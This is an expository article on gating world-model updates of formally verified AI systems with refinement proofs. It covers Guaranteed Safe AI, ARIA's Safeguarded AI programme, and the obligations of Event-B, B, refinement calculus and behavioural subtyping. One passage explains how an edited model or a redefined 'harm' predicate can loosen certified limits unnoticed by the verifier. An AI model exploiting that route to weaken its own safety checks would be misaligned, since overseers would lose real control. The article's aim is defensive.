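# Refinement proofs as a condition for updating the world model of a verified AI system

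## What is a world model in a verified AI system, and why does changing it matter?

A verified AI system comes with a mathematical proof that its behaviour will stay within stated limits, or a proven bound on the probability that it will. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, called the world model, and applies to the real surroundings only as far as the model fits them. World models contain mistakes and go out of date, so someone eventually has to replace them. When that happens, the existing proof still applies only to the old model.

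Software engineers face a related problem when they develop a program in stages, from an abstract description down to running code. They rely on a relation called refinement. A new description refines an old one if every behaviour of the new one matches a behaviour that the old one permits. Methods such as Event-B and the B method turn this relation into a list of proof obligations, which are specific statements that the developer must prove before going on. One could likewise let a new world model take effect only with a proof that it refines the old one. It is not obvious that this would make updates safer, because engineers cannot build the world to fit a model the way they build a program to fit its description.

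### Model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and described it as three interacting parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment can respond to the AI system's actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof or bound it accepts is the certificate for that system, model and specification.

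Certificates are useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people who trust that code don't need to understand the AI system or trust whatever produced the proof.

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It might show, for example, that small changes to a photograph never change the label a classifier gives it. But harm comes from the effects of a system's outputs, so a proof about harm needs a model of how those outputs affect the world.

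In the formal version of the definition, a policy π (the AI system) takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A single distribution is enough when modellers know the odds, but a set can also represent what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where modellers know the possibilities but have no grounds for weighting them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, by listing what a person might do and requiring the verifier to establish safety for every item on the list. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls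 in a permissible range.

Because ψ takes both the policy π and the model m as arguments, a certificate applies only to that pair. If a new model m′ replaces m and the policy stays the same, ψ(π, m′) is a different quantity, which the old certificate does not bound.

Much of machine learning uses "world model" differently, to mean a learned internal representation that helps an agent predict what it will see next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such models often predict well but leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies that a safety argument rests on. Her argument is conceptual and she reports no measurements, but it explains why a more accurate predictor is not automatically a better basis for a certificate.

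### Coverage

In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to overapproximate them conservatively, which means allowing more than can really happen.

Let R be the set of behaviours that can really occur when the system runs, and M the set that the world model allows. If every behaviour in M is acceptable and R lies inside M, then every behaviour in R is acceptable. The verifier establishes the first premise. The second is called coverage, and engineers have to argue for it from measurements, audits and knowledge of the domain, because proof-checking cannot establish it. Extra behaviours in M do not make the system less safe, but they reduce its performance, since it has to guard against events that never happen.

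Coverage can fail even when the proofs are correct. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. The proofs were about software, and the behaviours they covered did not include the attack.

"If feasible" is a concession, because nobody can be sure of having listed everything for crowds or economies. One remedy is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. In a very simple example, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. We can then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in the real world. If ε is 0.001, this bound falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps.

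Some critics object that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents of world models reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This seems largely right, but making assumptions explicit also allows somebody to edit them.

### A warehouse vehicle

Suppose a warehouse vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The world model allows any constant braking rate b between 4 and 6 m/s² and assigns no probabilities within that range. The specification is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 8.3 m at the strongest braking and 12.5 m at the weakest. A controller that starts braking by the time the gap shrinks to 12.5 m therefore meets the specification at every braking rate the model allows.

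The certificate is the one line of arithmetic showing that if b is at least 4, then v²/2b is at most 12.5. It does not depend on the upper figure, 6. Coverage is the separate claim that braking on the real floor always achieves at least 4. If the brakes achieve only 3.5 on an oily patch, the vehicle needs 14.3 m to stop and reaches the obstacle still moving at about 3.5 m/s. The certificate is still valid, because it assumes that b is at least 4.

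### Why models change, and what a change can do

The plainest reason to update a model is that it was wrong, as in the oily patch example. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such errors and want monitors that check for signs of an inaccurate model while the system runs, along with a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. These measures only allow time to correct the model.

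A model that was right can also become wrong. For example, human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, so deploying the cars can undermine the assessment that justified it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that one should assume such shifts, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They also envisage that models learned from data will continue training at run time, which would make updates routine. The only way to avoid updates entirely is to use the top level of their scale of world-modelling strategies, where there is no world model and the specification must hold in every possible world. Few useful specifications would meet that requirement, and the vehicle's would not, since some possible floors have no friction.

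So models will change, and a change can loosen the constraints on a system even when the specification stays the same. If someone raises the lower braking figure from 4 to 5, the verifier will accept a gap of 10 m, though the specification is still "never hits the obstacle". The new figure might reflect better brakes, a typing error, or a wish for more deliveries per hour. Because the verifier takes the model as given, its result is the same in each case.

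Richer specifications offer more ways for this to happen. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of requiring less than a 1 in 10,000 probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. Editing the model's dynamics can lower the computed probability. Redefining "harmed" can also lower it, because Dalrymple allows modellers to define that predicate in the same language as the dynamics. The probability can also fall if more people come to harm in the new model when the AI does nothing, because fewer of the harms under the AI then count against it, even if the AI's behaviour is unchanged.

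Dalrymple's safeguard is human review. Models and specifications sit in a version control system, which records every change, and people audit every patch, including those that AI systems propose. He calls the audited models a "root of trust" for certification. Review will catch a 4 that has become a 5, but it is harder to be confident about a model with thousands of interacting parts, where an edit may have effects far from where it was made.

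A refinement gate would add a mechanical test that lets a new world model take effect only if the verifier accepts a proof that it refines the old one. Running the verifier again on the new model alone would certify the 10 m gap, whereas the gate compares the two models with each other. If the new model refines the old, a rule that was safe for everything the old model allowed is also safe for everything the new one allows, so the 12.5 m rule keeps its certificate. But the gate doesn't compare either model with the warehouse. It would accept the edit from 4 to 5, because the old model already permitted every braking rate that remains, so a separate argument is needed to show that the new model covers the braking rates that occur in the warehouse.

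### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI is probably the largest attempt to build tools for this kind of system. The £59m programme is funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that backs speculative research. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published its thesis in February 2024. The plan was to use frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within verified limits. Separate strands of work covered modelling and proof tools, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids.

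ARIA planned for model updates from early on. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), its call for theoretical work that April, lists what a modelling language should offer. Users might state and verify relations between models, including "sound abstraction (behavioural containment)", which is close to what a refinement proof establishes. The agency also wanted version control under which small changes to a component require only small changes to the certificates. This would limit the work of updating certificates, but the list doesn't make containment a condition for accepting a change. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded projects lists 22 theory teams, whose ultimate goal includes sound overapproximation of a wide range of application domains. A second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £14.2m for software and interfaces, including ways for people to update models and specifications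 after counterexamples are found.

The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive by default. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical domains and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* overview page, it is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Nora Ammann is now director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

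In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18m meant for machine learning has gone to the tools. She adds that the programme now aims to make society more resilient, partly because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The turn to cybersecurity changes what a world model typically looks like. In a rolling call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do, and Dalrymple and colleagues had already counted it as a world model in their example of translating code between programming languages. A threat model also goes out of date whenever attackers find a new technique.

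Ammann is more specific than the earlier documents about maintaining models, although she describes requirements, not yet a finished product. Users and AI agents should be able to branch and merge versions of a model as structured mathematical objects, so that a failed merge identifies the constraint it would violate. The system should keep a record of dead ends and store certificates alongside the world models they certify. When a certificate fails, the next round of search should use the counterexample. The most relevant requirement here is "proof-aware writes", which means that the database can require a proof to accompany a change, and that it checks constraints incrementally instead of rechecking everything.

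A database with proof-aware writes could enforce a refinement gate. Ammann does not say which proof would have to accompany a new world model. The question is awkward because a world model is not a theorem, and no proof shows, for example, that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up, and she relies on human auditors, with monitoring at run time, to keep those sound. Before the auditors begin, a machine could check a proof that the new model refines the previous one.

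## What does a refinement proof require in Event-B, the B method, refinement calculus and behavioural subtyping?

In practice, a refinement proof consists of several smaller proofs, and anyone setting up a refinement gate has to decide which ones to require. Four established methods each provide a list. Event-B and its ancestor, the B method, are used to engineer safety-critical systems. The refinement calculus is a mathematical theory of programs. Behavioural subtyping comes from object-oriented programming and defines when one kind of object can stand in for another. Each method defines exactly when a new description may replace an old one, though none was designed for updating world models and their criteria appear to conflict.

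### Events, guards and invariants

Event-B describes a system as a state together with the events that can change it. Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, puts constants and the axioms about them into "contexts" and everything that changes into "machines". A machine has variables v, whose current values are its state, and an invariant I(v), which is a condition that must hold in every state the machine can reach. Each event has a guard G, which states when the event can occur, and an action Q, which relates the values v before the event to the values v′ after it. An event may also have parameters x, such as which of several doors opens. Written out, an event looks like this:

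any x where G(x, v) then Q(x, v, v′) end

If several values of v′ satisfy Q, the action can produce any of them, and if several events have true guards, any of those events can occur next. A machine can therefore serve as a simple world model that specifies which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are.

Hoang's running example is a club that offers courses. The state is the set of open courses, and the invariant is that their number never exceeds a limit m. One event opens courses. Its guard is that fewer than m courses are open, and its action replaces the set with any larger one that stays within the limit.

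Every machine has to meet some proof obligations before refinement comes into it. Invariant preservation is

I(v), G(x, v), Q(x, v, v′) ⊢ I(v′)

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right must follow from the assumptions on its left. If the invariant holds and an event occurs, the invariant must still hold afterwards. A similar obligation covers the initial state, so together they amount to a proof by induction that I holds in every reachable state. In the club, closing courses obviously preserves the limit, because taking courses out of a set cannot make it larger.

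Feasibility requires the action to have at least one possible result whenever the guard is true:

I(v), G(x, v) ⊢ ∃v′ · Q(x, v, v′)

The club's event for opening a course satisfies feasibility. If fewer than m courses are open, some course is still closed, because the axioms say m is no larger than the number of courses, and opening that course stays within the limit. An event that replaces a natural number with a smaller one fails at 0 unless its guard excludes 0. Without the feasibility requirement, a guard could be true when the event could not happen.

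### A zone that is clear or blocked

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's first world model records only whether the zone ahead is clear or blocked, and a new model records the distance d, in metres, to the nearest obstacle.

```
Old machine:  zone is clear or blocked
  proceed    when zone = clear     then zone := clear
  obstruct   when zone = clear     then zone := blocked
  remove     when zone = blocked   then zone := clear

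New machine:  d is at least 0
  proceed    when d ≥ 15      then d := d − 2
  obstruct   when d ≥ 12.5    then d := any value from 0 up to, not including, 12.5
  remove     when d < 12.5    then d := any value of at least 12.5
  roll       when d ≥ 13.5    then d := d − 1
```

In "proceed" the vehicle drives on for one more step at 10 m/s. In "obstruct" something comes too close, and in "remove" it goes away. The new machine adds "roll", in which an obstacle rolls a metre nearer. (Event-B's built-in numbers are integers, so a modeller would count in decimetres, but metres are easier to read.)

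The two machines have no variable in common, so nothing can be said about refinement until somebody states how their states correspond. Event-B calls this statement the gluing invariant and writes it J(v, w), where v stands for the old variables and w for the new ones. It is the abstraction relation between the two models. Here it is

zone = clear if and only if d ≥ 12.5

because 12.5 m is the distance the vehicle needs to stop at the weakest braking the model allows.

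Now take an old event with guard G and action Q, and the new event that refines it, with parameters y, guard H and action R. Hoang gives one obligation for the pair:

I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w), R(y, w, w′) ⊢ ∃x, v′ · G(x, v) ∧ Q(x, v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′)

Whenever the new event takes the new machine from w to w′, the old event must be able to take the old machine from the corresponding state v to some state v′ corresponding to w′. This requires three conditions to hold of the old machine, which Event-B checks separately.

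The old guard has to hold. This obligation is called guard strengthening, since a stronger condition is one that holds in fewer states:

I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w) ⊢ G(x, v)

For "proceed", the proof must show that the zone is clear whenever d is at least 15 m. This holds because any distance of 12.5 m or more counts as clear. A new guard of d ≥ 10 would fail, because the new event could then occur at d = 11, where the zone counts as blocked, and the old vehicle never proceeds into a blocked zone. One such counterexample is enough to refuse the refinement.

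The old action has to allow the result (simulation), and the resulting states have to correspond again (preservation of the gluing invariant). Both obligations start from the same assumptions:

I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w), R(y, w, w′) ⊢ Q(x, v, v′)

I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w), R(y, w, w′) ⊢ J(v′, w′)

In the old machine, a step forward leaves the zone clear. In the new machine, a 2 m step from at least 15 m leaves at least 13 m, which still counts as clear, so both obligations hold. With 3 m steps, the vehicle could go from 15 m to 12 m. Calling the zone clear would then break the gluing invariant, and calling it blocked would contradict the old action. The 15 m guard would still pass guard strengthening, so checking guards alone would not reveal the problem.

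Strictly, these formulas must also specify which x and v′ they refer to. In the example, the old action does this, since it always leaves the zone clear. When the old event leaves a choice open, the prover has to find a suitable value, and the Rodin Handbook's *Refinement* page, part of the documentation for the main Event-B tool, warns that such existence proofs are often hard. Event-B therefore lets the modeller supply the value, or a condition describing it, as a "witness", which is added to the assumptions. In the club example, an old event closes any set cs of courses and its refinement closes a single course c, so the witness is cs = {c}. A further obligation is to prove that some value satisfies the witness, which is trivial for an equation like this one.

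A modeller can split the old event "obstruct" into one new event for a falling pallet and another for a person stepping out, provided that each refines "obstruct" separately. The modeller can also merge several old events into one if their actions are identical. The new event's guard must then imply that at least one of the old guards holds.

### Events the old machine did not have

No old event corresponds to "roll". Event-B treats it as a refinement of "skip", an imaginary event that can always occur and changes nothing. Guard strengthening is then trivial, and what remains is to show that the new state still corresponds to the *unchanged* old state:

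I(v), J(v, w), H(y, w), R(y, w, w′) ⊢ J(v, w′)

The guard on "roll" ensures this. An obstacle that starts at least 13.5 m away ends up at least 12.5 m away, so the zone stays clear. Without the guard, an obstacle could roll from 13 m to 12 m and turn a clear zone into a blocked one, which skip does not allow. The old machine allows that change under the name "obstruct", so the modeller would have to present that part of the rolling as a case of "obstruct".

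A new event that refines skip is invisible in the old machine, and this creates a different problem. It could go on occurring forever, so that nothing the old machine describes ever happened again. To rule this out, a modeller can mark the event as convergent and name a variant V, a quantity that counts down:

I, G ⊢ V(v) ∈ ℕ

I, G, Q ⊢ V(v′) < V(v)

Here I, G and Q belong to the machine that contains the convergent event. The variant must be a natural number whenever the event can occur, and each occurrence must lower it. Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so eventually another event must occur or the machine stops. For "roll", the variant can be the distance if the modeller measures it in decimetres, since each occurrence lowers it by 10. The variant can also be a finite set that loses members with each occurrence. When Hoang adds an event for registering participants, his variant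 is the set of all pairs of an open course and a participant not yet registered for it, and each registration removes a pair. A modeller who can't yet prove convergence can mark the event as "anticipated". The event must then not increase the variant, and the modeller can leave the proof that it decreases the variant to a later refinement.

### What guard strengthening leaves open

The obligations so far stop the new machine from doing anything that the old one could not do, but they don't require it to do anything. Hallerstede points out in *On the Purpose of Event-B Proof Obligations* that a modeller may strengthen a guard all the way to "false", so that the event never occurs. An Event-B machine often contains both a controller and its surroundings, and guard strengthening applies equally to the events of both. It therefore allows a modeller to set the guard of "proceed" to false, which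 gives a vehicle that never moves, or the guard of "obstruct" to false, which gives a warehouse in which nothing ever comes too close.

Hallerstede's remedy is an enabledness obligation, which runs the other way. If the old event could occur, then the new event, or one of a named set of other new events, must be able to occur:

I(v), J(v, w), G(v) ⊢ H(w) ∨ (the guard of another named event)

If the set contains only the new event, enabledness and guard strengthening together imply that the old and new guards are equivalent under the gluing invariant. For "proceed", the new guard would have to be exactly d ≥ 12.5. A guard of d ≥ 15 would fail, because at d = 14 the old vehicle could proceed and the new one could not. Hoang describes a weaker condition, relative deadlock-freeness, which requires only that if *some* old event could occur, some new event can. The example meets this condition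 because at 14 m an obstacle can still roll closer or something can get in the way.

The modeller decides whether to impose these extra obligations. Hallerstede defends this as a deliberate feature of Event-B, which has no single fixed account of what a machine's behaviour is. Modellers choose obligations that suit a sequential program, a reactive system or whatever else they are describing. For a refinement gate, the rule "the new model must refine the old one in Event-B" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether enabledness and convergence must also be proved.

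Once the list is settled, software can generate the individual obligations from the two machines. Rodin does this, and so does Cataño's *pyeb* (2025), in which users write the machines as Python classes. *pyeb* passes each obligation to Z3, an automatic solver, and reports the ones Z3 cannot prove. In his case study of sequential algorithms, Cataño used the reported errors to correct his models.

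### Operations with preconditions: the B method

Event-B grew out of the B method, which the railway industry has used for safety-critical software. In B, the basic unit is an operation that somebody calls. Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009), in *Refining interfaces*, write it as

PRE P THEN S END

where P is the precondition and S, which B calls a substitution, describes the effect. The precondition tells callers when they may use the operation. Anyone who calls it when P is false has no promise about the result. In their example, a counter has an "increment" operation whose precondition is that the sum still fits into a Java integer.

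B writes [S]R for the condition that must hold before S to make sure that R holds afterwards. The obligation to preserve the invariant is then I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I. It looks much like the Event-B version, with the precondition where the guard used to be. The difference appears on refinement. Déharbe and colleagues summarise B's rules: the new component has exactly the same operations, with the same names, parameters and results; each new operation is applicable whenever the old one was; and when the old one was applicable, the behaviour of the new one is compatible with something the old one could have done. If P is the old precondition and P′ the new one, applicability means

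I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ P′

so the implication runs from old to new, while guard strengthening runs from new to old.

In B, the compatibility condition for the initial states is [New]¬[Old]¬J, where New and Old are the two initialisations. The inner part, [Old]¬J, means that every way of starting the old machine fails to match the new state. Its negation means that at least one way matches. The outer [New] requires this for every way of starting the new machine. This is the same idea as simulation in Event-B, with the two negations expressing "there exists". The obligation for operations follows the same pattern.

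For example, the vehicle might have an operation called "stop" that has precondition d ≥ 12.5 and guarantees that the vehicle comes to rest before the obstacle. Under the applicability rule, a new version with precondition d ≥ 10 and the same guarantee is a refinement, because any controller that could rely on the old version can rely on the new one. A new version with precondition d ≥ 15 is not a refinement, because a controller that calls "stop" at 13 m would lose the guarantee it had before the update.

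Déharbe and colleagues wrote their paper because B's rule about identical interfaces is strict. They wanted to run the counter on smart cards that had no 32-bit integers, so the parameters had to change type. Researchers had already proposed a looser relation, retrenchment, for such cases, but Déharbe and colleagues found a way to adapt the interface within ordinary refinement. A world model also has an interface, made up of the actions it accepts and the observations it returns. A gate that applied B's rule literally would reject any model with an additional sensor reading until someone found a similar workaround.

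### Weakest preconditions

Comparing guards with preconditions requires a common measure. The refinement calculus has one in Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) defines the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) as the set of all starting states from which S can be relied on to finish with the condition Q true. It is called "weakest" because it is the least demanding precondition that suffices.

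For a simple assignment, substitution gives the weakest precondition. Let S be the 2 m step d := d − 2, and let Q be d ≥ 12.5, which means the vehicle can still stop afterwards. Replacing d by d − 2 in Q gives d − 2 ≥ 12.5, or d ≥ 14.5. The 15 m guard on "proceed" is therefore slightly stronger than necessary.

Choices need more care, and it matters who makes them. Back and von Wright describe programs as contracts between agents. If our own agent makes the choice, one good option is enough. If someone else does, every option has to be good, and they call this a demonic choice. When a world model leaves something open, it is safest to treat the choice as demonic, since the controller has no say in it. Braking is a choice of this kind. Let S be the program "the floor picks a braking rate b between 4 and 6 m/s²; the vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, uses up 50/b metres of the gap", and let Q be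 that d is still at least 0. Then

wp(S, Q) = (d ≥ 50/b for every b from 4 to 6) = (d ≥ 12.5)

This is the vehicle's certificate from before, now as a weakest precondition.

A program T refines S if, for every postcondition Q,

wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(T, Q)

so T can be relied on to establish Q wherever S could. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, use the same definition and give its informal meaning: T satisfies every specification that S satisfies. The quantifier over Q does a lot of the work here. A comparison for one Q would show only that one guarantee survives, and the person who wrote T might not know which guarantees other people had proved about S.

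In the braking example, suppose T restricts b to between 5 and 6. T then allows fewer outcomes than S, so for any Q, wp(T, Q) holds wherever wp(S, Q) does, and T refines S. If T instead lets b go down to 3.5, as on the oily patch, it does not refine S, because it no longer guarantees, as S does, that the vehicle stops in time at 13 m.

Morgan and colleagues give an example of a program improved in two ways at once. The old program halves x if x is divisible by 2, and divides it by 3 if it is divisible by 3. For x = 6 it may do either, with result 3 or 2. For x = 7 neither condition holds and the program fails. The new program halves x if it is even, and otherwise divides it by 3, rounding down. For x = 6 it always gives 3, and for x = 7 it gives 2. The new program is a refinement because its result is more definite where the old program worked, and because it also works for inputs on which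 the old one failed, a failure no user could have relied on.

The general rule follows from how Morgan and colleagues treat specifications. They write [pre, post] for a program known only by its specification, which means "starting from a state where pre holds, reach a state where post holds", and give it a weakest precondition like any other program:

wp([pre, post], Q) = pre ∧ (post ⇒ Q, for all final values of the variables)

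We can make the right-hand side true in more states either by weakening pre or by strengthening post, because a stronger post implies more conditions Q. A refinement may therefore weaken preconditions and make results more definite, as in B.

Morgan and colleagues also show that replacing a fragment of a program with a refinement of that fragment refines the whole program. The proof covers programs built from sequences, conditionals and loops. World models built in other ways would need their own proof. The property would be useful for them because an update to a large model usually changes only one component.

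### Behavioural subtyping

In object-oriented programming, a subtype is a kind of object that a program may use in place of another kind, the supertype. Compilers check that their operations have compatible inputs and outputs. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, argue that this check is too weak. For example, a stack returns the item added last and a queue returns the item added first, but both might have operations called "put" and "get" with identical types. A compiler could therefore accept either in place of the other, and most programs written for a stack would go wrong if given a queue. Liskov and Wing require that any property provable about objects of the supertype also hold for objects of the subtype. They restrict this requirement to safety properties, meaning properties that rule out something bad happening.

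Liskov and Wing's main example is a bag, which holds a limited number of integers and whose "get" removes an arbitrary one. A stack of limited size is a subtype of the bag. It removes the item added last, which the bag's "get" could also have removed. To compare the two, they use an abstraction function A that turns a stack into a bag by discarding the order of the items. A serves as the gluing invariant, but it must be a function, so each new value corresponds to at most one old value. Several new values may share an old one, as when both 13 m and 20 m count as "clear".

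The definition has rules for the types of inputs and outputs and for exceptions (a subtype may not signal errors that callers of the supertype don't expect). The rules about behaviour are the ones that matter for models:

- **Invariant rule.** If a new value s satisfies the new invariant, A(s) satisfies the old one.
- **Precondition rule.** The old precondition, applied to A(s), implies the new precondition.
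- **Postcondition rule.** The new postcondition implies the old one, applied to the values of A before and after the call.
- **History rule.** Take any two states in the life of an object, one earlier than the other. If they satisfy the new type's constraint, their images under A satisfy the old type's constraint.

As in B, the old precondition must imply the new one. This is why 32-bit integers are not a subtype of 64-bit integers, since a program written for 64-bit integers may rely on a calculation that overflows in 32 bits. Liskov and Wing's postcondition rule is a little stricter than the refinement calculus, because it requires the new postcondition to imply the old one even for calls that the old precondition ruled out. The refinement calculus does not require this for those calls.

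The history rule has no direct counterpart among the Event-B obligations above. A constraint, in Liskov and Wing's sense, is a statement about pairs of states, for example that the capacity of a bag never changes. No invariant can express this, because an invariant describes one state at a time. In a world model, a constraint might be that the vehicle's load stays the same during a journey. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* calls the condition between two types the "constraint rule" and instead uses "history rule" for a way of proving a property of a single type by checking each of its operations.

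Liskov and Wing needed constraints because a subtype can have extra operations. Their stack, a subtype of bag, adds swap_top, which replaces the top item. If one user knows an object only as a bag and another user, who knows it is a stack, calls swap_top on it, the first user sees a change that no bag operation made. The constraint approach allows this if the extra operation respects the bag's constraint, which swap_top does because it leaves the capacity unchanged. Their alternative definition uses no constraints and requires the programmer to explain each extra operation as a sequence of inherited ones. For swap_top, the sequence is a pop followed by a push.

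Event-B is stricter than behavioural subtyping about new operations. A new event must refine skip, and swap_top does not, because it usually changes the stack's contents when the stack is viewed as a bag. An Event-B modeller therefore could not add it as a new event. A gate based on subtyping would accept some new kinds of environment behaviour that a gate based on Event-B would reject. Liskov and Wing revised their paper in 1999 under the title *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints*.

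### Why guards get stronger and preconditions get weaker

The two versions of the vehicle example now lead to opposite results with the same numbers. The old condition is d ≥ 12.5 in both.

| New condition | As a guard on "proceed" | As a precondition of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 15 | Accepted | Rejected: at 13 m the old promise is gone |
| d ≥ 10 | Rejected: at 11 m the old event could not occur | Accepted, if the promise stays the same |

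Event-B strengthens guards, while the B method, the refinement calculus and behavioural subtyping weaken preconditions. This looks like a disagreement about what refinement is, but both changes satisfy the definition in terms of weakest preconditions. Back and von Wright have a construct for each kind of condition. Put in front of a program S, they give

wp(precondition p, then S; Q) = p ∧ wp(S, Q)

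wp(guard g, then S; Q) = g ⇒ wp(S, Q)

Weakening p makes the formula with "and" true in more states. Strengthening g does the same for the formula with "implies", because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Refinement means that the weakest precondition holds in at least as many states as before, for every Q, so a refinement can weaken p or strengthen g.

The formulas reflect what happens when the condition is false. Calling an operation outside its precondition may lead to anything, including a crash, so no Q is guaranteed. Replacing "anything may happen" with something definite can only help the caller. An event whose guard is false does not happen, so it cannot produce a bad result. Replacing "this may happen" with "this does not happen" leaves fewer results to check. A guard of "false" satisfies every Q, including impossible ones, but the resulting program, which theorists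 call "magic", cannot be built.

Hallerstede shows how close the two readings are. If an Event-B modeller adds the enabledness obligation for a single event, the old condition must imply the new one, which is B's applicability rule. Guard strengthening already requires the new condition to imply the old one, so together the two rules require the conditions to be equivalent, although the modeller may express them differently.

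He also remarks that the informal description of a guard, as a condition necessary for an event to occur, leaves open which of the two readings applies. Context usually settles this in a program, but may not in a world model. Suppose a model contains the line "if the floor is dry, braking achieves at least 4 m/s²". If "dry" is a guard, braking on a wet floor does not occur. The weakest precondition for avoiding a collision is then true on every wet floor, at any distance, so a verifier would certify a controller that brakes there. If "dry" is a precondition, the model does not specify what happens when the controller brakes on a wet floor. The weakest precondition is then false there, so the verifier would certify a controller only after somebody proved that it never brakes on wet floors.

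## Which properties survive refinement?

A refinement gate is attractive because guarantees proved for the old model carry over to the new one without a fresh proof, provided they are requirements on each individual behaviour. Guarantees about what *could* happen, or about how behaviours compare with each other, may be lost, and people want some of these guarantees from AI systems.

### Requirements on every behaviour

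Take a behaviour to be the complete record of one run, from its first state onwards. Let O be the set of behaviours that the old model allows with a given controller, N the set that the new model allows with the same controller, and P the set of all behaviours that have some desired property, such as never hitting the obstacle. The old certificate shows that O ⊆ P. If a refinement proof shows that N ⊆ O, then

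N ⊆ O ⊆ P

and so N ⊆ P. The argument uses nothing about P except that it is a set of behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a P a trace property.

When the two models describe states in different terms, their behaviours must be translated before they can be compared. Let α map each new behaviour to an old one using the abstraction relation. Refinement then means α(N) ⊆ O, which gives α(N) ⊆ P, so the new model has the *translated* property. In the warehouse, a proof that the vehicle never proceeds into a blocked zone becomes a proof that it never proceeds with an obstacle less than 12.5 m away, because the abstraction relation equates "blocked" with that distance. If the relation set the boundary at 5 m, the guarantee would be far less useful despite having the same wording, because it would only rule out proceeding with an obstacle less than 5 m away.

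### Progress and deadlock

P can also be a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Event-B refinement can lose these properties because its basic obligations compare single steps. Proving them doesn't guarantee that a complete new run matches a complete old run, since the new run may stop early or spend forever on events that are invisible in the old machine.

Schneider, Treharne and colleagues (2014), in *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement*, illustrate this with a lift that has two events, "top" and "ground". A developer might prove that whenever the lift goes to the top, it eventually goes to the ground floor. In linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always" and F means "eventually", this is

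G([top] ⇒ F[ground])

A refinement adds events for opening and closing the doors and lets the lift move only when they are closed. The lift might now never come down, either because the doors open and close forever or because the machine deadlocks (reaches a state in which no event can occur) with the doors open.

Schneider and colleagues prove that an LTL property φ of one machine carries over to the last machine in a chain of refinements under three conditions:

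- The last machine cannot deadlock.
- It has no "anticipated" events left, so developers have proved that none of the added events can go on forever by themselves.
- φ depends only on events that the earlier machine already had. More exactly, deleting all other events from a run never changes whether φ holds.

The proof takes any run of the last machine. The run is infinite because the machine never deadlocks, and it contains infinitely many of the earlier machine's events because the added events cannot continue forever without one. Deleting the added events leaves a complete run of the earlier machine, which satisfies φ. By the third condition, the run of the last machine also satisfies φ.

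The property "every event is top or ground" shows why the third condition is needed. It holds for the first lift but fails as soon as a door moves. The theorem similarly excludes the "next" operator of LTL, because a new event can come between two old ones. If a refinement splits an event, the property has to be translated. For example, "obstruct" in the warehouse would become "a pallet falls or a person steps out".

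A second example, a vending machine, shows that modellers cannot postpone convergence proofs if a gate is to protect progress properties. In the first version, choosing a snack always leads eventually to the machine dispensing one. The second version adds payment as an anticipated event, and the property fails because a customer could insert coins forever. It still fails in the third version. In the fourth, the machine accepts money only while its stock exceeds the customer's credit, so payments must eventually stop and the property holds again. The temporary failure is harmless for a developer who builds only the fourth version. But a world model goes into use as soon as the gate accepts it, so each accepted model has to meet the conditions for the last machine in the chain.

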